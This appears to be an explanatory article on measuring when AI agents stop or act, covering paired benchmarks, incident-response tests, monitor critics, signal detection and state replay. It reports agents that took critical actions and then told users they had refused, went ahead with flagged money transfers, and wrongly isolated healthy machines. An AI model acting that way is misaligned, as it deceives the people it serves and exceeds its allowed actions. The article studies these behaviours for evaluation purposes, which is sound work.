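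Each model ran each task only once, and the margin of error on a model's paired accuracy is about 5.5 points either way. When Liu and colleagues ran two of the models three times, individual task results flipped between runs, but overall scores moved by about 3 points or less. An agent's perfect behavior on one pair is therefore weak evidence. The average over many pairs is much stronger evidence, and testers who care about a particular hazard should run its pair repeatedly.

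Another problem is that changing "one detail" can change more than one thing. A file label in capital letters that forbids deletion differs from an ordinary label in both its meaning and how alarming it looks. To separate the two, testers could add a third version with a label that is also in capitals but says the files are safe to delete. An agent that stops there too is probably reacting to the capitals.

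### Acting first and claiming to have refused

In 115 of the should-stop runs (2.6%), the agent took a critical action and then told the user that it had refused or held back. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in about one in ten of the should-stop tasks that involved changing something. A tester who read only the replies would have marked all 115 runs as correct. Liu and colleagues also checked the log, so 98 of the runs failed. The other 17 passed because they came from tasks that asked only for information, where the grade depends only on the reply.

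Sometimes the agent acted before it noticed the problem. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In other runs the agent noticed the problem and acted anyway. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for example, acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing but still transferred $500. In the categories where the problem appears during the work, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output in 74% of the failures.

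Three models, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, tried to transfer $5,000,000 that they should not have sent. The transfers failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money. A τ-bench-style check of the final state would have passed all three models because the balance was unchanged. The pass would be accurate as a measure of harm in that environment, since no money moved, but the agents' judgment played no part in preventing the transfers.

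The opposite mismatch is more common. In 17.8% of the should-stop runs, the agent did not take the action, but it also did not refuse or ask anything. AgentAbstain scores these runs as failures because the agent may have broken down and the user is left with nothing to act on. A study of outcomes might count them as harm avoided. Testers should report them separately, so that readers can see how many of the harmless runs included any sign that the agent had recognized the hazard.

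### Agents that contain threats and raise false alarms

In some jobs, holding back is dangerous. An agent that defends a company's network should isolate a machine that an attacker controls, but isolating a healthy one can take a service down. An agent that isolates every machine will catch the attacker, but it will also isolate the healthy machines.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models in this position, each on 40 simulated incidents. In each incident, an attacker starts with a phishing email, uses stolen passwords and tries to copy the company's data. The agent has 15 steps to read logs and emails, and it can isolate machines, block web domains or reset user accounts. Some of what it reads is false evidence that the attacker planted.

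All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against innocent targets. Barnes's false-positive rate is the share of incidents with at least one wrong containment. The post *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026) extends the test to eight models, of which the newer Claude models had the highest false-positive rates.

| | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Wrong containments per correct one |
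|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 0.79 |

The first two columns rise together, while the third hardly changes except for Opus 4.6. This suggests that most of these models differ more in how readily they act than in how well they choose their targets. Sonnet 4.6 made a mistake in twice as many incidents as Sonnet 4.5, but made slightly fewer mistakes per correct containment. Restraint also let attacks continue. Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing in 15 of its 40 incidents, and the attacker reached the final stage in all 15.

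The problem didn't show in OpenSec's overall reward, for much the same reason that it didn't show in τ-bench's. An agent earns 1 point for a correct containment and loses 0.5 for a wrong one, but *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the benchmark's leaderboard, caps the penalty at 1 point for each type of action. After wrongly isolating two machines, an agent therefore loses only the 0.1 points deducted for every step when it isolates another. There is no penalty for missing the attacker. Barnes acknowledges that an agent could earn a high reward by containing everything. GPT-5.2 earned more (3.07) than the more restrained Sonnet 4.5 (2.37). Scoring a contain-everything policy alongside the models would have shown how much of that reward required judgment.

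GPT-5.2's wrong containments seemed habitual. It looked up trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% of its containments, counting both right and wrong ones. *Frontier security agents lack restraint* reports that the model regularly and wrongly isolated the machine that has the same role in each attack, and that it blocked harmless billing and personnel websites. A twin scenario in which isolating that machine is correct would show whether the evidence affected the model's choice.

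OpenSec has no such twins, and every incident contains a real attack, so we can't tell from the results what these agents would do when there is no attack. Forty incidents per model is also a small sample. The leaderboard's settings may have made the models look worse than they are, because they limited each reply to 600 tokens (roughly 450 words) and gave Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 no extra room to reason before acting.

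### From the hazard to the stop

A good result on paired cases shows that the hazard causes the agent to stop, but the stop may still make no difference to what happens next. Liu and colleagues say that they score the decision to act or abstain, not its effects. In the server example, A's 85-point difference would be the same whether the later check caught every hazardous change that went ahead or none of them.

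The result also doesn't compare A with another agent. Agent B stops 80% of hazardous changes and 3% of harmless ones, a difference of 77 points. B therefore also stops because of the hazards, and does much better than every trivial policy. The company has to run B on the same changes to learn how many of A's 90 correct stops B would have missed.

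## Running a weaker agent on the same cases

The company can run both agents on the same 1,000 changes, resetting the test environment after each run, to find out which of A's stops B would have missed. B is then a *matched baseline*, a comparator that handles the same cases with everything kept equal except the feature being tested. The runs are easy, but testers make most of their mistakes beforehand, when they choose the comparator and decide what to keep equal, or afterwards, when they count the results.

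### Writing down the comparison

Under ICH E9(R1), a guideline for clinical trials, researchers should specify the patients, the treatments, the outcome, how they will handle events that disrupt the treatment, and the number that will summarize the result. Zhang applies the same five items to agents. In the server example, the company might specify them as follows.

| Item | Server example |
|---|---|
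| Cases | 100 hazardous and 900 harmless changes |
| Agents | A and B, with the model version, tools, prompt and budget of each |
| Outcome | Whether the change took effect, according to the server's log, and whether an outage followed |
| Disruptions | Rerun the change if the test server fails; keep the run if the agent itself crashes or times out |
| Summary | A's stop rate minus B's, separately for hazardous and harmless changes |

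The company should choose the changes without looking at how A handled them. If it picked the hazardous ones from A's past successes, A would have an unfair advantage.

Disrupted runs are easy to overlook. A test server failure has nothing to do with either agent, so the company can rerun the change. But if A times out because it investigated for too long, it would probably do the same in service, and dropping the run would hide that. A timeout before the change takes effect prevents an outage just as a stop does, but the company should count it separately.

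One study in Zhang's review excluded every pair of runs in which either had an infrastructure failure. This removed only 2 of 113 cases, both because of repeated timeouts in the same condition. Even so few exclusions can matter, because the result of comparing two good agents can depend on very few cases.

Zhang would also have the company report how many times it ran each agent on each change, and whether the runs shared anything, such as a random seed. A shared seed controls less than it seems to, because two different models will turn the same random numbers into different text. In longer tasks, a weaker agent may also fail early and never reach the dangerous decision. Testers can avoid this by starting both agents from a saved state.

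### Choosing the comparator

Different comparators answer different questions.

| Comparator | Question |
|---|---|
| An earlier or smaller model | What does the better model change? |
| The same agent without the option to stop | What do this agent's stops change? |
| A fixed rule, such as stopping every change to a live database | Does the job need an agent's judgment? |
| A person | What would change if staff made these decisions? |
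| Current practice | What would change if the company put A into service? |

Someone deciding whether to buy A usually needs to compare it with current practice, which might be agent B, an engineer with a checklist, or B with an engineer reviewing some of its changes. The comparison should include every part of that practice.

Fixed rules are easy to run and make an informative comparison. If a rule that stops every change to a live database caught 88 hazards with few wrong stops, A's 90 would look much less impressive. Human engineers are harder to compare against because they remember changes they have already seen, so each engineer should judge a change only once and without seeing what the agents did.

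Taking away A's option to stop measures the effect of its stops, which averted 27 outages. The effect of using A instead of B is a different quantity, and here it was only 3 outages averted.

### Adding the option to quit

The quitting experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues makes this kind of comparison, since each of the 12 models served as its own baseline on the same 144 scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent a harmless but incomplete request, such as giving a delivery driver access to a house without specifying which of several people with similar names was meant. A language model simulated the tools and generated situations designed to lead the agent into mistakes.

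Every model ran under three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting. The second allowed the agent to quit whenever it wanted. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A researcher who knew nothing about the test scenarios wrote the third prompt, so its wording is less likely to have been tailored to those scenarios. The table gives safety scores on a scale of 0 to 3, including an average calculated from the published scores of all 12 models.

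| | No mention of quitting | May quit | Must quit if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 | 1.47 | 2.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 1.28 | 1.87 |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 | 1.77 | 2.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Average of 12 models | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1.19 |

The average gain from the first prompt to the third was 0.39 points across all models and 0.64 for the six proprietary models. Less than half of the 0.39 came from permission to quit, and the rest came from telling the agents when to quit. A tester who ran only the first and third prompts would have attributed the effect of the instructions to the option to quit.

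Even the first comparison probably doesn't isolate the effect of having the option to quit. Quitting worked exactly like giving a final answer that explained why the agent couldn't safely proceed, and the agents could already give final answers under the first prompt. Bonagiri and colleagues don't report how often the agents did so. The experiment measures the effect of *mentioning* quitting, which is still useful to anyone deciding what to put in a prompt.

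Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 points on average across the 12 models, but GPT-4o's fell from 1.18 to 0.87. Llama 3.1 8B quit fewer than 1% of tasks even when told that it must quit if unsure, so the third prompt barely changed how often that model quit. Another weakness is that Qwen3-32B scored every run and was also one of the models tested.

### What to keep equal

A and B should get the same tools, permissions, prompt, starting state, and limits on time and spending. They should also run in the same *harness*, the software that passes the model's actions to the tools and the results back to the model. If A has a tool that lists which services depend on a server and B doesn't, the company may measure the effect of the tool instead of the effect of the agents' choices.

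Both agents need the same grader, and the grader itself needs checking. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) describes a web-agent benchmark on which human experts rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet the best agent, but GPT-4o came first when GPT-4o-mini did the grading.

The company should not equalize anything that results from the agents' own ability. Suppose A makes five checks before a typical change and B makes two. A may catch more hazards because it makes more checks, so forcing both agents to make three, or adjusting for the number of checks in the analysis, would remove part of the effect the company wants to measure. Zhang likewise argues that if a new component makes an agent think for longer, the extra thinking is part of the component's effect.

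By contrast, if the company sets a limit in advance and applies it to both agents, it can test which agent is better for the same money. Zhang discusses a study in which Hajimiri and colleagues gave a plain web agent 15 steps instead of 10 and trimmed the page descriptions it read. The gains that more elaborate agents had shown over the plain one often disappeared. Those gains were real for anyone who deployed the elaborate agents as designed, but a buyer with a fixed budget might have done as well with the plain one.

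The company also shouldn't look only at the cases where A did something in particular, such as making an extra check. In Zhang's example, a check has no effect, every run succeeds with probability 50%, like a coin flip, and A happens to make the check only in runs that are going to succeed. If B runs independently on the same cases and also succeeds half the time, A's success rate in the selected cases is 100% and B's is 50%, so the check appears to add 50 percentage points. Pairing the cases doesn't fix this, because they were selected by what happened in A's runs.

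### Models from different developers

When testers compare a strong model from one developer with a weak one from another, they often attribute the difference in results to capability. This is a mistake because the models also differ in their training data, their safety training and how their developers serve them. Huang points out that a score measures a whole configuration of model, harness, tools, prompt, stopping rule and budget. A claim about the model alone requires testing each model in several harnesses and several models in each harness.

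Developers seem to differ in how ready their models are to stop. Liu and colleagues separated this readiness from the ability to recognize when to stop, and found that Anthropic's models were close to neutral, Google's leaned towards acting, and open-weight models fell in between. A weak Google model might therefore let more hazards through than a strong Anthropic model partly because Google's models are generally less ready to stop.

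Using two models from the same developer is better, but newer models often differ both in how well they distinguish cases and in how inclined they are to act. GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.4 at distinguishing the cases in which it should stop, but it was also more inclined to act. The cleanest comparison is probably between one model given more time to reason and the same model given less. If the company only wants to choose between two products, it doesn't have to separate these differences, because it will be buying the whole configuration.

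### Simulated users who change with the agent

Many tests use a language model to play the person who gives the agent its task. Even if the simulated user gets the same description in both runs, it can become a different person depending on what the agent says. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 30-year-old man talking to two health coaches. The first coach uses technical language about training, and the model playing the man starts to answer like a serious athlete. The second talks more generally, and the model starts to play someone less active. If the simulated man then prefers the second coach, that may be because the coach is better or because the model is now playing someone who is easier to please.

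Unlike a real person's past, a simulated person's past can change depending on which agent he talks to, because the language model fills in whatever its description leaves out, based partly on the conversation so far. In the server example, A might ask the simulated engineer whether the database has a backup. If the case description doesn't mention one, the model has to make up an answer and may tell A yes and B no, so the agents are no longer working on the same case.

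Lin and colleagues tested for this with *negative control outcomes*, which are facts about the user that the agent can't have affected. In one experiment, simulated users discussed a book with an agent instructed to be either positive or negative about it, then answered questions on topics such as their race, citizenship and political party. Real people's answers should have the same distribution with both versions of the agent, apart from chance. The simulated users' answers often differed between the versions, by amounts that varied widely with the model playing them. When the experiment used films instead of books, the two smallest and oldest models showed very little difference, possibly because they are worse at inferring a consistent character from a conversation.

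Lin and colleagues took details that the simulated users had given about themselves, added them to the description, and kept them the same for both versions of the agent. The difference usually shrank over several rounds of this, but for some models it barely changed. Details closely related to the task worked best, while general ones such as income and marital status sometimes increased the difference at first.

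The two agents in these experiments had opposite instructions, so two ordinary agents might cause less drift, but the remedy takes little work. The company can write every relevant fact into the case, including the backup, the maintenance window and who owns the service. After each run, it can ask the simulated engineer about a few of those facts and check that the answers are the same for A and B. For simple cases, a fixed script can replace the simulated user.

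### Counting the cases where the agents differ

Suppose the company has done all this and run each agent once on each of the 100 hazardous changes.

| | B stops | B goes ahead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stops | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| A goes ahead | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

There are 18 discordant cases. A stopped 14 that B let through, and B stopped 4 that A let through, so A's stop rate is 10 percentage points higher. The standard error of a paired difference is

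√(14 + 4 − (14 − 4)² ÷ 100) ÷ 100 = 4.1 percentage points,

which gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 18 points.

McNemar's test measures how surprising the split would be if the two agents were equally likely to stop a change. Each discordant case would then be like a fair coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 in 18 tosses, in either direction, is about 0.03. The test doesn't use the 76 changes that both agents stopped or the 6 that neither stopped.

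If the company had given A and B separate sets of 100 hazardous changes and got the same two stop rates, the interval would have been wider, about 0 to 20 points. The company would have needed almost 50% more changes to match the precision of the paired design. Pairing helps here because the agents tend to stop the same changes.

With 18 informative cases, small decisions about the data matter. Suppose A timed out on 3 of the 14 changes that only A is counted as stopping. If the company drops those 3, the split becomes 11 to 4 and the probability rises from 0.03 to 0.12. The company should therefore choose its rule for timeouts before it sees the results.

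The later check misses 30% of the hazards that reach it, so choosing A over B prevents 4.2 outages on average and causes 1.2 others. The company could run the same test on the outages themselves, but with only five or six that occur with one agent and not the other, it would have little chance of detecting the difference. It should also make a second table for the 900 harmless changes, of which A wrongly stops 45 and B stops 27.

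The 4 changes that only B stopped could reflect chance, so Zhang warns against concluding that A is the worse agent for them. Two copies of the same agent that each had an 85% chance of stopping any given hazardous change would disagree on about 25 changes out of 100, with each copy alone stopping roughly 13. Running A twice on the same cases would help the company estimate how much of the disagreement is chance.

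More runs help less with this question than one might expect. In another of Zhang's examples, both agents succeed half the time on every task, and each runs three times per task. One agent will still score lower than the other on about 34% of tasks, although it isn't actually worse on any of them. Adding tasks makes that figure more stable but doesn't bring it closer to zero. Zhang suggests calculating an interval for each task, then reporting how many tasks are clearly worse and how many could be. None of the studies in the review did this.

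### Repeated runs are not new cases

If the company runs each agent five times on every hazardous change, it has 500 runs per agent but only 100 changes. Runs on the same change tend to turn out alike, so treating the 500 runs as separate cases makes the result look more certain than it is.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the size of this mistake by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, under two different prompts. On average over the models, about 80% of the problems ended in five passes or five failures. If ρ is the correlation between runs on the same problem and R is the number of runs, treating the runs as independent understates the variance by a factor of

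1 + (R − 1) × ρ.

The typical correlation was 0.74, so with five runs, the variance for a claim about new problems is about four times too small and the interval is about half as wide as it should be. If the claim is only about these 99 problems, the interval is about twice as wide as it should be. The company wants to know about future server changes, so it should worry about the interval being too narrow.

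The company should first average each agent's runs on each change. It then subtracts B's stop rate from A's for every change and works out the uncertainty from the 100 differences. It can also resample whole changes at random, with all their runs from both agents, and see how much the average difference varies. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) follows this approach for 15 tasks with five runs each. It puts the interval on the difference instead of checking whether the two agents' separate intervals overlap, because they can overlap even when the difference is clear. If the 100 hazardous changes are really 20 situations with five variants each, the company should resample the 20 situations.

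Zhou and colleagues calculate that, for the typical model, even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by only 14%. They recommend running each problem two or three times, which is enough to estimate how much the runs vary, and using the rest of the budget for more problems. They tested single answers at a setting with little randomness. Agents that take many steps may vary more between runs, which would make repetition more useful.

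Published rankings often don't meet this standard. Huang compared every pair of the ten highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. For 39 of the 45 pairs, the interval for the difference in scores included zero or the difference was under 2 points.

### Rescued and disrupted tasks

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, used a paired table to test a common safety measure. They trained a small model, the critic, to monitor an agent and predict whether it would fail. When the critic put the probability of failure above 60%, it either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's input.

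The critic predicted failures well. On tasks it had not seen in training, its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success 94% of the time. The paired results were much less encouraging. In one set of 100 question-answering tasks, an agent running on Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 58 without the critic. The following table comes from the published counts.

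| | Succeeds with critic | Fails with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without critic | 47 | 11 |
| Fails without critic | 7 | 35 |

The critic rescued 7 tasks and disrupted 11, for a net loss of 4. In one disrupted task, the agent immediately gave the correct answer to a question about a Cantonese slang word. After three interruptions, it changed its answer to Chinese characters, although the question called for the English term.

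Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the critic, r the share of those failures that it rescues, and d the share of successes that it disrupts. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d,

so the critic helps only when p is greater than d ÷ (r + d). In this example r is 7 out of 42 and d is 11 out of 58, which puts the break-even point at a failure rate of 53%. The agent failed only 42% of the time, so it had more successes to lose than failures to fix.

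This example has 18 discordant tasks, as the server example did, but a split of 11 to 7 could easily happen by chance (McNemar's test, p = 0.48). Some of the rescues and disruptions would presumably have happened without a critic. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that picking the better of two complete runs would raise this agent's success rate by 11 points. If neither run involved the critic, about 11 tasks in 100 go from failure to success because the agent tries again, which is more than the critic rescued.

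Another model, MiniMax-M2.1, had a larger drop than chance can explain. Its success rate on the same kind of task fell from 64% to 38% when the critic could undo its actions, while GLM-4.7 stayed at 70%. One reason is that MiniMax kept reacting to interruptions until it ran out of steps. It gave no answer in 46% of runs with the critic, compared with 3% without. If Vasudev and colleagues had excluded runs that ran out of steps, they would have missed much of the harm.

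The experiment also included a fixed rule that interrupted the agent at random moments, as often as the critic did. Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 57% of tasks alone, 51% with the critic, and 49% with the random interruptions. The difference between 51% and 49% is too small to detect with 100 tasks, so the critic's skill at prediction may have added nothing.

The critic did help slightly on a set of simulated household tasks that the agent nearly always failed, raising success from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues had used a 50-task pilot to predict an improvement, and they recommend such a pilot to anyone considering a critic. This is good advice, but with a success rate near 11%, a pilot of that size contains only five or six tasks that the agent normally gets right, so the estimate of how many successes the critic disrupts is very rough.

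### Better judgment or more readiness to stop

A stops a larger share of hazardous changes than B does, but it also stops a larger share of harmless ones, 5% against 3%. Some of its 10-point advantage may come from stopping changes more readily in general. If so, the company could get part of the benefit without using A, by making B more cautious.

Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to separate an agent's judgment from its readiness to stop. The theory assumes that each change gives the agent an impression of danger, which we can represent as a number. Hazardous changes produce higher numbers than safe ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The agent stops whenever the number exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version, both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. An agent with better judgment has less overlap between the groups, and an agent that is readier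 to stop has a lower threshold.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gives the standard formulas for refusals. If H is the share of hazards that the agent stops and F is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly stops,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. The quantity d′ measures judgment. The *criterion* c measures readiness, and a lower c means that the agent stops more readily. (If a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite, so testers usually add half a case to the count and one to the total.)

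| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Agent B | 80% | 3% | 2.72 | 0.52 |

To estimate how many hazards B would catch if it were as ready to stop as A, we keep B's d′ and change its false-stop rate to 5%. Its z(H) becomes z(5%) + 2.72 = 1.08, which corresponds to a hit rate of 86%. B would therefore catch about 86 of the 100 hazards, so readiness accounts for about 6 points of A's 10-point lead. Making A as reluctant to stop as B instead gives a slightly different split. A would then catch about 85 hazards, so readiness would account for 5 points.

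That leaves only 4 or 5 points for better judgment, and the company can't be confident even of those, because the difference in d′ is 0.20, with a 95% interval of very roughly −0.2 to 0.6. McNemar's test gave good evidence that A stops more hazards than B but none about why, and 100 hazardous changes are too few to settle that.

The same calculation helps explain why newer DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at stopping on paired scenarios. Liu and colleagues found that d′ hardly changed between generations, from 1.27 to 1.32, while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The models had become more reluctant to stop, but were about as able to recognize when they should. The meaning of c depends on what a study counts as a hit. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a hit is acting when one should, so a high c means reluctance to act.

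The calculation for B assumes that making it more cautious would not change its judgment. Some evidence suggests this is roughly true when a prompt is used to make a model more cautious. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were written by AI. Telling them that 80% of the texts were AI-written, rather than 20%, changed c by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14. If B's d′ changed by up to 0.14 in either direction, it would be predicted to catch between 83 and 89 hazards. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, would be a poor way to make B more cautious, because Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that it changed both judgment and readiness.

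Instead of relying on the formula, the company can tell B to be more careful and test it directly. It would adjust the wording of that instruction using a separate set of changes until B wrongly stops about 5% of harmless ones, then run B on the original 1,000. If the more cautious B catches 86 hazards, 14 will go ahead and about 4.2 will cause outages, compared with 3 for A. Paying for A would then prevent about one outage per thousand changes.

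## Replaying a decision with the other choice

In the server example, A and B face the same decision on every change. This is rare in longer jobs, because an agent's early steps determine which decisions it faces later. Suppose the company also gives both agents 100 longer jobs, each of which moves a service to new servers. Near the end of each job, the agent could delete the old database before the new copy is complete, but an agent that gets stuck earlier never faces that choice.

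| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs on which the agent reaches the hazard (of 100) | 80 | 20 |
| Stops at the hazard | 72 | 19 |
| Stop rate | 90% | 95% |
| Deletions that go ahead | 8 | 1 |

The two stop rates cover different jobs, so B's higher rate may not mean it is better at stopping. B reached the hazard on only 20 jobs, and those were probably the easy ones. Suppose A also reached it on those 20 and stopped every time. A's other 52 stops then came from 60 harder jobs, a rate of 87%, which lowers its overall rate to 90%. A would have the lower stop rate even though it did better on the jobs where both agents reached the hazard.

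The effect on outages also depends on the comparison. If the later check again catches 70% of the deletions, A's 72 stops prevent about 22 outages compared with going ahead each time. But using A instead of B adds about 2 outages, because 8 deletions go ahead instead of 1 (2.4 expected outages against 0.3). On at least 60 of the jobs, the danger arose only because A was capable enough to reach the deletion step.

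Comparing whole jobs measures this total correctly, but it doesn't show whether A chooses better than B at the hazard, because B is rarely in that position.

### Scoring only the cases an agent reached

If the company calculates each agent's stop rate only over the jobs on which that agent reached the hazard, it loses the benefit of giving both agents the same jobs, because the agent affects which jobs reach the hazard. Drug trials have the same problem when researchers compare only the surviving patients. A drug that keeps the sickest patients alive can make its survivors look less healthy on average.

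Keeping only the 20 jobs on which both agents reached the hazard is of limited help. Those jobs were easy enough for B to get that far, so they provide little information about the other 60. The agents may also reach the deletion in different states, for instance if A made a backup earlier and B didn't.

The *conditioned abstention rate* in AgentAbstain, the benchmark of paired should-act and should-stop tasks, has a similar weakness. It is the share of should-stop tasks that a model passes, counting only the pairs on which it passed the should-act version. Each model's ability therefore determines which tasks count, although Liu and colleagues say that the score isolates restraint from general ability. Gemini 3 Flash passed 91.7% of the should-act tasks, so its conditioned rate of 43.4% covers nearly all the pairs, while Kimi K2.5's rate of 53.2% covers only about two-thirds of them. Some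 of Kimi's ten-point lead could come from leaving out the pairs on which it failed the should-act task.

The bias in AgentAbstain seems small because passing one version of a pair is only weakly linked to passing the other. Claude Opus 4.7 passes 77.6% of the should-stop tasks in the pairs that count and 79.0% of all should-stop tasks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are 65.7% and 65.4%. Liu and colleagues could check this because every model ran every should-stop task. The company can't do the same for its 100 jobs because it has no record of what B would have done at the hazards B never reached.

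### Branching from a saved state

The company can create that record by putting B in front of the hazards that A reached. *Replay* means restoring a saved state from the middle of an episode and continuing from it with a different choice or a different agent. It takes four steps:

1. Save the state at the decision point, before A has started to reason about the deletion.
2. Restore it and continue in several ways: make the agent stop, make it go ahead, let A choose again, or let B choose.
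3. Repeat each of these branches, because continuations vary.
4. Run every continuation to the end, including the later check, and compare the outcomes.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, use a version of this to train agents that answer questions by searching for evidence. They restore the saved state twice, run the agent's chosen action in one copy and an alternative in the other, and let the same agent finish both. The difference between the final scores is a noisy measurement of the decision's value, which depends on the alternative and on the agent that finishes the task.

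The company can save the state after every step and find the decision points later. If the software saves only when the agent is about to send a delete command, it will miss every job on which the agent stopped without sending one.

A tester should also choose which decisions to replay before knowing how the jobs ended. Replaying only the jobs that ended in an outage will overestimate the danger. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), which uses a similar method to train programming agents, replays up to four decisions per run and favors those where the model was uncertain and the action would change something. This makes sense for training, but a tester who did the same would learn the average effect for those decisions, which may differ from the average for all decisions.

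### One state, eighty continuations

Suppose the company picks one saved state and runs each branch 20 times. The later check doesn't always run before the deletion does damage, so the same choice can lead to different outcomes.

| Branch | Stops (of 20) | Outages (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent must stop | 20 | 0 |
| Agent must go ahead | 0 | 6 |
| Agent A chooses | 18 | 1 |
| Agent B chooses | 15 | 2 |

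Going ahead led to 6 outages in 20 continuations, and stopping led to none. Stopping at this state lowers the chance of an outage by an estimated 30 percentage points (95% interval about 8 to 52). If the choice made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

When the agents choose for themselves, the difference between 1 outage and 2 is too small to interpret. The company can get a better estimate by combining the branches. The forced choices show how much harm a stop prevents (h = 0.30), and the free choices show how often each agent stops. The formula for harm averted then gives

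(0.90 − 0.75) × 0.30 = 0.045,

or about one outage for every 22 states like this one. As before, this assumes that the agents affect the outcome only through the stop. The estimate is also still rough, because it relies on stop rates from only 20 continuations each.

These results come from one state, and the deletion might be harmless on the next job. Running four branches 20 times at each of the 80 states would take 6,400 continuations. If the company can run only 1,600, running each branch 5 times at all 80 states is generally better than running it 20 times at 20 of them, because continuations from the same state tend to be similar.

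Starting near the end of a job saves time, but replay can still take a lot of compute. Li and colleagues ran only one continuation per decision, and replay took 133 of the 321 GPU-hours they used for training.

### Forcing a choice in a sandbox

To make A delete the database, the testers insert the delete command into its run and let A continue from there. They should do this only in a sandbox. A may notice the unintended deletion and restore the database from a backup. The branch then shows what happens when A deletes the database and repairs it, which may be less harmful than a deletion by an agent that saw nothing wrong with it.

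The problem is worst when the agent would almost never make the forced choice. Li and colleagues skip a decision when the model is nearly certain of its action, because it would hardly ever take the alternative. A tester can't always skip such decisions, since the stops that matter most may be the ones A is surest about. One option is to run the branch twice, once with A finishing the job and once with B, and compare the number of outages.

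The forced action also has to work. In a log of 20,000 replays by Li and colleagues, 12% of the alternative actions were immediately invalid. If the agent originally stopped and the replay forces a delete command that is mistyped, nothing is deleted and no outage follows, so stopping will seem to have made no difference.

In the branch where the agent must stop, if the simulation ends at the stop, the 0 in 20 result comes from the test's design, because an engineer might still delete the database by hand. The continuation should therefore include a simulated engineer, and A should stop as it normally does, whether by refusing, asking a question or handing the job over.

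### Handing the state to a weaker agent

Suppose the company restores all 80 states, gives each one to B, and finds that B stops in 60 of them. B goes ahead with the other 20 deletions, which cause about 6 outages, compared with 2.4 for A. B therefore causes 3.6 more outages than A in the replay, although it caused 2.1 fewer when each agent did the whole job.

Both results are correct. The replay shows what would happen if B took over from A at the hazard, while the original comparison shows what would happen if B did every job from the start. To choose between buying A and B, the company needs the original comparison. The replay is useful if the company wants to know whether A's choices at the hazard are better than B's, or is thinking of letting a cheaper model finish jobs that A began. The replay can also give some warning of what a more capable B might do once it reaches those hazards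 by itself. But the result applies only to the states that A reached, and hazards that B reached by itself might look different.

B also inherits A's history. If A wrote three steps earlier that the copy was probably incomplete, B may stop because of A's warning. B's choice can also depend on whether it treats the earlier text as its own. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues that presented the same false claim either as the model's own thought or as a message from a user, a tool or a memory. Changing the claim's apparent source changed the rate at which models explicitly corrected it by 23 to 93 percentage points.

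The company could run the handover twice, once with A's full history and once with only A's actions and the tool outputs. If B stops much less often without A's comments, some of B's apparent judgment came from A. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose handovers in both directions between pairs of models but have not tried them.

### Checking that the restored state is the same

So far we have assumed that the restored state behaves like the original. Li and colleagues call a sandbox *forkable* if a fixed series of actions has the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original. Copying the files isn't always enough to achieve this.

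Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into one such failure in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. They restored the database files, but the program kept using an older version in memory. There was no error message, and they noticed only because they compared the restored state with the saved one. If this happened in the company's test, a branch in which A stops could begin with the database already deleted by an earlier branch.

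In their main experiment, they found a problem that even this comparison would miss. They saved 24 states in AgentCE-Bench, a test environment in which tools can fail at random. The chance of failure was either 5% or 20%. A fixed script made all the choices, so no differences could come from a language model. They restored each state several times, confirmed that the copies were identical to the saved state, and compared how the runs continued.

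| Comparison | States that differed, 5% failure rate (of 24) | States that differed, 20% failure rate (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 | 20 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions, with the live run | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy, including the position in the random stream, with the live run | 0 | 0 |

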